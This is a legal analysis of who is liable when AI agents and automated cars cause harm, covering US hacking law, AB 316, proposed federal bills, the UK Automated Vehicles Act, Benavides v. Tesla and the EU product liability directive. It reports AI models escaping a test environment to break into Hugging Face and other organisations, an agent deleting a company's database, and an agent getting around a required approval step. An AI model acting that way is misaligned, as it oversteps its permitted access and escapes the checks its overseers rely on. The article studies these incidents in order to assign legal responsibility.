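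Alston & Bird's advisory distinguishes three cases: a user orders an agent to hack, a user gives vague instructions to an agent with known hacking abilities, and an agent does something nobody anticipated. Only the user who orders the hack is clearly guilty. OpenAI's test is hard to place among these cases because OpenAI told its models to hack but meant them to attack test software. The firm also warns that a company's legal position gets worse if it has ignored earlier warnings or switched off safety controls, so its later incidents are riskier than its first.

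### Can the victims sue under the same law?

A victim can sue under the CFAA only for loss caused by a violation of the Act. The standard of proof is lower in a civil claim than in a prosecution, but the victim must still show that the access was intentional.

The best-known civil case about an AI agent is easier to decide because a company intended the access. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser that can log in to customers' Amazon accounts and shop for them. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and alleges that it continued. A federal court ordered Perplexity to stop, finding that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims even though the customers had given permission. At the end of July 2026, that order was on hold while Perplexity appealed.

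The court focused on whether Perplexity knew that Amazon had withdrawn its permission, which it did, and didn't ask who had directed each login. So a developer can be liable under the CFAA for what its agent does on a customer's instructions, provided the developer itself decided to continue. No one at OpenAI made such a decision about Hugging Face.

On 2 June, a month before the break-in, President Trump signed an executive order telling prosecutors to prioritise cases of hacking with AI. But as Alston & Bird note, the order creates no new offence and doesn't widen the CFAA, so it can't make up for the missing intent.

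### Was OpenAI careless?

Negligence is a more promising claim for Hugging Face, because it doesn't require proof that anyone intended the break-in. Foreseeability looks like the easiest part to prove. OpenAI was testing how good its models were at breaking into computer systems, and it had relaxed their safeguards to get a realistic answer. It may not have been able to predict that they would attack Hugging Face, but courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable. The signs in late May also make it harder to argue that nobody could have expected the models to get out.

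OpenAI has a better argument that it took reasonable care. It had tried to isolate the test, and the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. Companies are not usually negligent for failing to fix flaws that nobody has discovered. Hugging Face could reply that OpenAI was testing how well the models could find such flaws, so it should have planned for them to succeed. OpenAI had also restarted its hacking tests only days after the security incident of 5 July, and a court would want to know what its staff understood at that point.

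By comparison, the break-ins by Anthropic's models seem less alarming as evidence about AI but stronger as evidence of negligence. Anthropic says people set up the tests incorrectly. A claimant would only need to show that someone connected a test to the internet by mistake and that a careful company would have checked, without explaining how the model works internally.

Either claim could still fail for the same reason as PocketOS's, because a hacked company's losses are mostly financial. Hugging Face doesn't seem about to bring either claim. In OpenAI's statement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

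Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them. "And yet no one could be liable under current law," he told Bloomberg, as quoted by Stanciuc. This seems right for criminal liability, and the Hugging Face break-in may already be an example. For civil liability, it holds only when everyone took reasonable care or the victim can't prove otherwise. In the incidents so far, a claimant could at least argue that someone failed to take reasonable care.

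Under the CFAA, the agent's independent choice of target is probably a complete defense to the charge. Autonomy did not have this effect in data protection or agency law. Air Canada was responsible for its chatbot's answer however the chatbot arrived at it.

### California's AB 316

California has tried to stop defendants in civil cases from using an AI's autonomy as a defense. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, if a defendant "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone, "it shall not be a defense" that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

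If Hugging Face sued in California, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from defending itself by saying that its models acted on their own. Hugging Face would still have to prove negligence or another ground for liability, and OpenAI could bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. AB 316 has no effect on federal criminal law.

Suppose the family of the cardiac patient sues both the hospital and the company that built its scheduling agent. AB 316 takes the same defence away from both, because it covers both users and developers of AI. The hospital can still argue that the developer sold it a defective agent, and the developer can still argue that the hospital should have had a nurse check the list. A court would divide the liability between them under California's ordinary rules on shared fault, which AB 316 does not change.

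The statute is also easier to get around than it looks. It stops defendants from arguing that the agent acted by itself, but they may still be able to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent doing what it did. In many cases the two arguments will rely on the same evidence. The statute probably matters most as a signal to judges that autonomy alone excuses nobody, which is roughly what the tribunal in *Moffatt* concluded without a statute.

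Congress might override AB 316. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and displace state AI laws. Whether that would include AB 316 would depend on the wording, since AB 316 changes a rule about lawsuits and doesn't regulate how developers build models.

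### What Washington proposed in the autumn

The incidents also produced several federal responses, which differ mainly in whether they rely on existing law.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks existing law should come first. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he objected to language that makes AI agents sound like people, which he sees as a way for companies to avoid liability. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that the FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

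Ferguson used to be known for being lenient with AI developers. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews, because he did not think a developer should answer for what customers might do with a general-purpose tool. He later had the order withdrawn. His positions on Rytr and OpenAI are consistent if he cares about who was using the tool, because Rytr's customers would have written the fake reviews, while OpenAI was running its own models.

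His comparison with a tool is weaker than his conclusion. Nobody told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face, and liability for a faulty tool usually depends on whether someone was careless. The FTC's general ban on unfair practices does apply even if the company meant no harm. It covers conduct that causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. But the ban fits awkwardly when the main victim is another technology company. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first violation unless it has already adopted a rule against the specific practice. Some of the experts who spoke to Johnson suggested that it could adopt one for hacking by agents.

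On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA. 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, describes the bill's terms. An agent's operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it had not put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

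The bill would therefore be stricter with developers than with operators, since a developer could be liable for something it merely should have known. This seems to be a change from Hawley's original plan. A few days earlier, he had proposed making companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI knew that its models could hack, so the argument would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

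A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would go further. The CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 7 October 2026). It would hold developers strictly liable, so Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI did anything wrong. Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

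The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". On 9 October the president's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. The task force didn't specify what would happen to companies that didn't comply, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

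| Response | Who is liable | For what | Under what standard | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC chairman's position | The company behind the agent | Unfair or deceptive practices | No intent needed; unfairness requires substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid | Existing law; investigation reported |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Operators and developers | Hacking by their agents, with criminal and civil penalties | Operators: knowledge. Developers: no reasonable safeguards, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack | Proposed, not law |
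| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | Harm that their AI causes to third parties | Strict liability | Draft, not law |
| White House position | Whoever existing law makes liable; Bessent speaks of "creators" | Whatever existing law covers | Mostly negligence in civil cases and intent in criminal ones | Policy, not legislation |

Bessent's statement goes well beyond the policy he was defending. Under existing law, the creators of an AI system are not liable for everything it generates, and they may owe nothing if they were careful. Taken literally, his statement is much closer to Trahan's draft.

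### The objections

The obvious objection to the White House's approach is that lawsuits only work if the company broke a law. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility for what they tell the models to do. Courts could eventually settle this one case at a time, but until then companies would have to guess what the law requires of them.

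The administration has also relied on promises. On 29 September, AI executives signed a set of safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, told ABC News that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure" (*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Ferguson might answer, correctly, that the FTC can act against companies that break public promises, but this gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

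The Hawley-Murphy bill faces political and legal objections. Most of the Republicans at Hawley's hearing worried that new rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. OpenAI didn't publicly oppose the plan, and told Roll Call it wanted to work with Hawley on federal safety legislation.

The legal objection seems stronger to me-too critics of broad hacking laws, who complained for years that the CFAA covered too much.

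American criminal law normally reserves prison for people who knew they were taking a serious risk. Murphy has said executives could go to jail if their products cause damage, and "should have known" is a low threshold for jailing someone. Congress could meet part of this objection by keeping the lower standard for civil claims and requiring recklessness for criminal charges. Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help much in any case, because such laws are meant to apply equally to every technology.

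Developers could object more specifically that both bills could discourage safety testing. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure happened during tests of dangerous abilities, which OpenAI uses to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. A company that never ran such tests would have had no incident in July, but might have released a more dangerous model in August. This is a fair reason to write the law carefully, but not to make Hugging Face pay for harm caused by OpenAI's testing, because OpenAI chose to run the test and was much better placed to contain it.

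Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that Hawley and his allies argue liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks. Strict liability may or may not make companies spend more on safety than negligence does, depending on the details. Hawley also sponsors the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products.

### When the agent belongs to a customer

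These proposals would change how legal responsibility is divided between developer and deployer most in cases where a customer's agent does the hacking, as when Alice's personal assistant broke into the cloud storage company in IMDA's example.

Probably nobody has committed a crime under the present CFAA, because neither Alice nor the company that built the assistant intended the break-in. If the storage company sued in California, AB 316 would stop both of them from blaming the assistant's autonomy, but the storage company would still need to show that one of them had been careless.

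Under the Hawley-Murphy bill as 葉 describes it, Alice would not be liable because she didn't know that her assistant would do such a thing. The developer could be liable if it should have known that the assistant could hack and had not taken reasonable precautions. Under Trahan's draft, the developer would have to pay even if its precautions were excellent. If one company trained the model and another built the assistant around it, it might be difficult to decide which is the developer.

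A business that deploys agents would face more liability than Alice. If a bank keeps using an agent after seeing it break into other companies' systems, it has the knowledge that the Hawley-Murphy bill requires, and both the bank and the developer would be liable.

Neither bill would necessarily determine who ultimately pays, because companies can shift the cost by contract. Arnold (2023) made two relevant recommendations in a statement to a group of senators, long before the Hugging Face break-in. In the version published by LawAI, a legal research group, Arnold recommended joint and several liability for harm involving AI, which would let the victim recover the full amount from any responsible party. Arnold also suggested limiting powerful developers' ability to make their customers reimburse them. Without such a limit, the developer of Alice's assistant could pay the storage company and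 then recover the money from Alice under its terms of use.

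## Self-driving cars: statutes that move responsibility to the developer

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is probably the clearest example of a law that moves responsibility because a machine has taken over from a person. Once the Act is fully in force, a person behind the wheel will not be guilty of speeding or dangerous driving if an authorised system was driving the car. A company, usually the developer, will be responsible to the government for how the car drives. Congress has not yet gone this far for AI agents.

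### What the government authorises

These rules apply only after the transport secretary has authorised the vehicle. To be authorised, the vehicle must pass a self-driving test, which requires that its maker intended it to travel autonomously and that it can do so safely and legally.

A vehicle drives "autonomously" only if its equipment controls its motion and nobody monitors the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs a person to watch the road fails this test, however rarely that person has to act. The other two requirements are looser. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules.

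The government has to explain, in a statement of safety principles, what counts as safe. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft statement, proposes the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver. Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought this too low for a machine. The department answers that it is higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes drunk or distracted drivers.

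A car may pass the test on a dry motorway and fail it in a snowy town. Each authorisation must therefore specify where and when the system may drive, how the user turns it on and off, and whether someone must sit in the driving seat, ready to take over.

Every authorised vehicle must also have an authorised self-driving entity, a company of good repute and sound finances that has general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the test. SCL's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* expects this to be the company developing the car, or possibly the software supplier, but never an individual user. The government will therefore know in advance which company to pursue. By contrast, after an agent deleted PocketOS's database, four companies could each point to something another had controlled.

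For cars that need nobody in the driving seat, the Act also provides for a licensed operator, which must detect and deal with problems during the journey. A taxi company that runs such cars is their deployer, and it would have this responsibility alongside the developer's. So even this statute mainly releases the individual in the driving seat, not deployers in general.

### The person in the driving seat

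The Act calls this person the user-in-charge. Suppose a commuter turns on an authorised system on a motorway and starts reading a novel. The system then drives at 70 mph through roadworks where the limit is 50. Under Part 2, she has committed no offence, because she is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives while the system is on.

The commuter is no longer criminally liable for speeding, and the company has a regulatory duty instead of being convicted in her place. The infraction gives the transport secretary grounds to suspend or withdraw the authorisation, which may cover every car of that type, and losing it would cost a carmaker far more than a speeding fine. The government can also fine the company or issue a redress notice. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that a redress notice can cover even "inconvenience" or "annoyance" to other road users.

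For most other purposes the commuter is still the driver. She must have a licence and be sober, because the immunity doesn't cover a driver's condition or qualifications. She must pay tolls, and she is responsible for where the car is parked if she chooses to get out. She commits an offence if she turns the system on when any careful user could see that the car was dangerous, for example because of a disintegrating tyre. She loses her immunity if she tampers with the equipment to make the system work somewhere it isn't authorised.

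Responsibility returns to her in stages. If it starts to rain and the car is authorised to drive itself only on dry roads, it issues a transition demand, requiring her to take control within a set period. She must be able to perceive the demand, even if she has a disability, and the period must be long enough for her to get ready. The car must continue to drive safely until the period ends.

If she takes over in time but the system has already brought the car too close to a lorry, she is not guilty of any resulting offence, provided she then drives carefully and competently. If she ignores the demand to take over and keeps reading, she becomes responsible when the period ends. Even then, the car must deal safely with her failure to respond. If it doesn't, for example because it carries on at full speed, she stays immune for any offence that results.

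The scheme is careful, but much of its protection depends on the length of the transition period, which the Act leaves to later rules. The draft safety principles don't cover the safety of the handover either. A commuter also has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. She would need the car's records to do so, and the company that holds them may have an interest in showing that she was driving. The Act lets the government require companies to collect and share this data, which seems essential for the immunity to work in practice.

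### Insurers pay first

The immunity covers only criminal offences. For compensation, Britain relies on an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the injured person, who doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.

The insurer can then recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the injured person, such as a manufacturer that sold a defective car. If the insurer can't prove a defect, it bears the loss and passes it on to car owners through premiums. So the developer pays only if some other rule makes it liable.

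This is recourse, one of the three meanings of "shifting" responsibility. It works much like the scheme that IMDA's working group discussed for AI agents, in which one company pays the victim immediately and seeks contributions later. It particularly helps people hurt by cars that sometimes drive themselves, because they can claim from the same insurer whether the human or the system was driving. The insurer and the manufacturer, which can both afford experts, can argue about who was driving afterwards.

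### How much of this is in force?

The 2018 statute is already in force (Simmons & Simmons, *Liability to Licensing*, 2026), but it applies only to vehicles that the government has listed or authorised as self-driving. Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force. Its first significant operational part, a permit system for driverless taxis and buses, took effect in May 2026 (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, 2026).

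Nobody can have the new immunity yet, because it requires an authorised vehicle. The transport secretary can't authorise any vehicle until the safety principles take effect, and the government plans to put them before Parliament in 2027 (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). Through its Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme, the government aims to implement the whole Act that year.

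London's first robotaxis, Uber cars with Wayve's driving system, hold ordinary private hire licences, so they legally need a human driver, and the new permit route was still unused in September (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). A month later, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found that no fully driverless passenger service had started anywhere in Europe. The British scheme is therefore good evidence of how legislators can move responsibility, but there is no evidence yet of how well it works after a crash.

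### California's notices to manufacturers

Driverless taxis have exposed a gap in California's traffic law, under which police write tickets to drivers. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because nobody was in the driver's seat.

Since 1 July 2026, California's AB 1777 has allowed an officer to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to a self-driving car's manufacturer, which must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles. California counts a company that installs self-driving technology in cars built by another company as a manufacturer. Waymo is therefore responsible for its taxis' driving, even though Jaguar built many of the cars.

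The notice mainly gives the department a record of violations to consider when deciding whether to restrict or suspend a company's permit. It is not a ticket and carries no automatic fine. Much as Britain has, California has turned a driver's traffic offence into a matter between the developer and its regulator. The change was easier in California because a Waymo has no human driver to release from responsibility, and the company that developed the system also runs the taxis.

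### Driver assistance and *Benavides v. Tesla*

Most cars people call self-driving only assist a human driver. Engineers call a system Level 2 if it can steer and control speed but the driver must watch the road throughout. Under the British test, a car with such a system is not autonomous, so its driver gets no immunity.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a crash involving George McGee's Tesla Model S, which had a Level 2 system called Autopilot. On 25 April 2019, McGee was driving home on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides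 Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He later testified that he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs. Neither side disputed that in the last five seconds before the crash, McGee was better able than Tesla to prevent it.

But Tesla had controlled how the system worked and when drivers could use it. The owner's manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let them turn it on elsewhere, including on this road. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but the car did not brake or sound an alarm about them. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for not paying attention. He often got around the lockout by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into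 drive. Tesla recorded the misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame, but Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial. She reasoned that McGee's admitted carelessness did not by itself prove that he was solely to blame, because he had also testified that he was counting on Autopilot to prevent a crash (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

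In August 2025 the jury put the victims' losses at $129 million and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla owed only its own share, about $43 million, because defendants in Florida generally don't have to cover each other's shares. McGee had already settled. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. In total, Tesla owed about $243 million.

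Tesla and the victims disagree about whether Tesla must pay all of it. Michigan Public (2025) reports that they agreed before the trial to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla says this means three times its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to $172 million. The victims say it means three times the full $129 million, so the cap would not reduce the total.

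Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending that summer. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). A coalition of business groups also objected to what it saw as a new duty to adopt non-standard safety features (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026).

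The punitive award looks like the most vulnerable part of the verdict. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns against large punitive awards, argues in its brief that Florida reserves punitive damages for conduct close to manslaughter. It says Autopilot met industry standards and that Tesla had tried to reduce misuse. It also cites *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages over an Autopilot crash. This is a serious argument because federal courts usually follow state appeal courts on questions of state law. But the brief challenges only the punitive award, so Tesla could still owe the $43 million even if the challenge succeeds.

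Tesla's best argument against liability is about causation. The victims' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. But McGee said he thought the car would stop for an obstacle. Only Tesla could have fixed the main alleged defects, which Marquette Law School identifies as letting drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and doing too little to keep them attentive.

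The verdict made the developer liable too, but left the driver with most of the blame. Tesla was liable partly because Autopilot still needed a driver but allowed him to behave as if it didn't. Before the crash, Tesla had stated in a commercial that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", although there is no evidence that McGee saw it. Tesla's liability didn't depend on Autopilot being autonomous in the British sense.

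From January 2027, companies in Britain may not describe a car as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" in marketing to users unless the government has listed or authorised it as such. Simmons & Simmons do not include "Autopilot" in their list of restricted words, but the Act also creates a broader offence of misleading people into thinking that an unauthorised car can drive itself.

### The moral crumple zone

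A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology and the companies behind it. The blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest when the system failed, even if that person had little real control. Tesla's critics accuse it of shifting blame in this way.

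One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious errors, which became the focus of attention afterwards, but they also had little practice flying by hand at high altitude because of automation.

The idea also fits the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in Arizona in 2018. The car detected her more than five seconds before it hit her but repeatedly misclassified her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's self-driving system was in control. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

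McGee fits the description less well. He was speeding, he had pressed the pedal himself, and he could have stopped the car if he had looked up. It was fair to blame him, though it might have been unfair to blame only him. Elish's idea is a useful warning about where blame tends to go, but a jury can't use it to decide whether a driver's share should be 67% or 30%. To decide that, the jury has to ask what the driver could have done.

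The British immunity protects the commuter from being blamed for the car's driving while she reads her novel. She risks being blamed again at the handover, when she has to understand a traffic situation she hasn't been watching. If the transition period is too short, she will become legally responsible before she has any real control. An office worker can end up in the same position. If an AI agent asks an employee to approve 300 actions a day, he will soon approve them without reading them, and the company can cite his approval to blame him when something goes wrong.

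### Could a similar law cover an office agent?

A similar statute for a general-purpose agent that reads a company's email, pays invoices, edits contracts and books travel would make the developer, rather than the employee who started the agent, responsible for mistakes it made while working unsupervised. Five features make such a transfer workable for cars, and an office agent has some of them.

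Driving is a defined task with written rules. Millions of people do it, and examiners have long experience of judging whether somebody drives well enough. Nobody can say what a careful and competent office worker does in general, because paying an invoice and editing a contract have little in common. A legislator could define a narrower task, such as paying invoices under £5,000 from suppliers the company has already approved. An agent that did only this might pass a sensible test, but it would no longer be general-purpose.

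Prior authorisation would be even harder to apply to office agents, because it depends on the product in use being the one the government assessed. The owner of an authorised car doesn't normally add new sensors or rewrite its driving instructions, although carmakers do change their software after sale. A company that deploys an office agent routinely connects it to new databases, gives it new permissions and writes its instructions. In a self-driving car, one company controls both how the system tends to behave and most of the setting in which it works. The developer of an office agent controls how the agent tends to behave, but the deployer controls much of its setting. Making the developer responsible for everything would therefore include responsibility for permissions it never saw.

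A clear moment of handover is in one way easier to arrange for an office agent than for a car, because the agent can usually leave an invoice unpaid until somebody looks at it, and a car at 70 mph can't just stop and wait. But it is hard to make sure that the agent asks for review when it should. Although a car can detect rain or the end of a motorway, an agent may not detect that a routine-looking payment is fraudulent. In one of IMDA's real examples, an agent that needed approval found a way around the approval step.

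An office agent meets the recorded-data condition most easily, because software can log every instruction, approval and action. But it matters who keeps the log: Marquette Law School reports suggestions at the *Benavides* trial that Tesla had deleted crash data. A statute would have to require whoever runs the agent to preserve the log and share it with the other parties. Even a complete log might not settle who was responsible, since it can show that the agent followed a vague instruction but not whether the developer should have anticipated it.

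Businesses generally don't have to insure against an AI agent's mistakes, and insurers have far less experience of pricing those mistakes than car accidents. British drivers have had to insure against injuring other people since the 1930s, so for self-driving cars Parliament only had to extend policies that cars already needed. Unless legislators required similar cover for AI agents, a company harmed by an agent could recover only what the developer was able to pay.

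## Product liability: the manufacturer's control after sale

Britain's self-driving law covers a single task that a regulator can test in advance, while the European Union also has a rule for products in general. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by its defective products, however careful it was. The Directive replaces a 1985 law and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that first reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected that date in May, moving it one day earlier.

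The 1985 law was written on the assumption that a manufacturer loses control of a product when it sells it. But a company that sells an AI agent can often change how the agent behaves long after the sale. Under the new Directive, it remains liable for many defects that appear while it can still make such changes.

### Who can claim, and for what

Software is a product under the Directive whether customers install it on their own computers or use it over the internet. The company that develops an AI system is its manufacturer, and so is a company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand. Information is not a product, so the rules don't apply to the contents of an e-book. That leaves some doubt about whether they cover an agent that only gives bad advice. The case is clearer when the agent itself carries out a harmful action, because the harm comes from running the software.

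Only individuals can claim, whether or not they bought the product. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data. The Directive excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for work, and to data used even partly for work. Individuals cannot claim for purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination alone.

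These limits rule out several of the earlier claims. PocketOS is a company and lost business records, Moffatt lost only money, and Mobley's complaint is about discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. The Directive won't change that, because it doesn't cover lost money. But the family of the cardiac patient who died after an agent moved him down a hospital's list could claim under it if the agent was defective.

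Under the Directive, the family could claim against the developer but not the hospital, because an organisation that merely uses a product is not its manufacturer. The hospital is still liable under national rules on negligence and contract, which the Directive does not change, so the family could claim against both.

The hospital's carelessness also doesn't reduce what the developer owes the family, though national law may let the developer recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. In *Benavides*, Tesla owed the victims only its 33% share of their compensation, but under the Directive a carmaker in that position would owe them all of it. A manufacturer can't limit its liability to injured people in its terms of use either.

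Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers create or supply it outside commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company, not the software's developers, is liable for the software's defects. An AI company that lets anyone download a model may not qualify for the exemption if its licence restricts what people can do with the model or if it gives the model away to attract business. The supply is also commercial if the company takes personal data in return and uses them for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility.

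### Is an unwanted action a defect?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test concerns safety, not fitness for use, and it depends on what the public at large may expect. An agent that books a noisy hotel its user didn't want isn't defective in this sense.

Developers can take this objection further, because some products hurt people without being defective, as a sharp kitchen knife does. Herbosch accepts that AI decision-making, like human decision-making, is inherently imperfect and will inevitably cause some harm. Suppose the hospital's agent wrongly delays one patient in 50,000, where human schedulers used to delay five. The patient's death doesn't by itself show that the agent was less safe than people could expect.

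The reply relies on the Directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its aims. According to recital 32, manufacturers should be liable for the harm if they give a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". Read literally, this would make developers liable for almost all harm from unexpected behaviour. But recitals only help courts interpret the articles, and Article 7 merely lists a product's ability to keep learning among the circumstances to consider.

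The recital's narrower reasoning is more convincing. People may legitimately expect software designers to prevent hazardous behaviour, so a developer can't defend itself just by saying the behaviour was unexpected. The claimant must still show that the agent was less safe than it should have been.

How hard it is to judge whether an agent is defective depends on the action. Nobody expects a household agent to disable a boiler's temperature limit, however good its average record. An agent that ranks heart patients is harder to judge, and a court would probably want to compare its error rate with that of hospital staff or similar systems. Under Article 7, a court cannot find a product defective only because a better one exists. The same rule covers updates, so a developer that fixes a problem does not thereby admit that the earlier version was defective.

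Warnings don't make a dangerous product safe either. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council add that foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. This could help someone injured after an employee approved an agent's action without reading it, because the developer should have expected such approvals.

### When does the manufacturer's control end?

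Under Article 4, a manufacturer has control if it adds a component, supplies an update or modifies the product, or if it agrees to another company doing so. It also has control if it can supply updates, whether or not it does. This definition is broad enough that a developer may still control an agent it has ignored for two years.

Control matters mainly because it removes a defence. Under Article 11, a manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market, for example because a careless repair caused it later. An agent's developer can't use this defence if the defect results from software within its control, including an update. So if an update causes a previously safe agent to delete its users' family photographs, the developer is liable for the loss.

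A developer also loses the defence if the agent is defective because it lacks an update it needed to stay safe. The Directive doesn't require anyone to supply updates, but a company that could have supplied one may be liable for a defect caused by its absence. The company isn't responsible for the missing update if it supplied it and the owner didn't install it.

Another defence, the development risk defence, may be more useful to developers. A manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. That means the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, even if the company did not have it. Article 11 also refers to the period when the product was within the manufacturer's control, so a developer that can still update its agent may have to keep up with research published after the sale. After the Hugging Face break-in,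 a developer would struggle to claim that nobody could have discovered that agents sometimes get around restrictions. The defence might work better for a more specific flaw that no known test would have revealed.

### A household agent that chooses its own supplier

Suppose Marta buys a hub that runs an AI agent to look after her home. The hub maker built the agent around another company's model. One winter the heating is weak, and the agent decides the boiler needs new control software. It searches the web, chooses a supplier that neither Marta nor the hub maker has heard of, and buys and installs the software. The software ignores the boiler's temperature limit, and tap water scalds Marta's daughter.

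The supplier is liable because it made a defective product. If the supplier is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative may be liable too. But the operator of a small foreign website may have neither, and may have no money to pay compensation.

The hub maker integrated the model into the finished product, so it is liable for any defective component added within its control. The agent found the boiler software on the open web, and under recital 18 a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. The hub maker would presumably have consented to the installation if the agent had found the software in the hub maker's own app store.

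Marta can reply that the hub did much more than allow a connection, because the hub maker's own software chose, bought and installed the component. Article 4 covers integration that the manufacturer "performs", and arguably a manufacturer performs what its agent does. No court has decided this. The definition seems to have been written for choices made by a company or a customer, not by the product.

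Marta has an easier argument that doesn't depend on who controlled the component. A hub that installs unknown software on a boiler without checking that the temperature limit still works is not as safe as people may expect. The agent had this defect when the hub maker sold it. The hub maker can hardly defend itself by saying that the agent made the choice, because the alleged defect is that the agent could make such choices unchecked.

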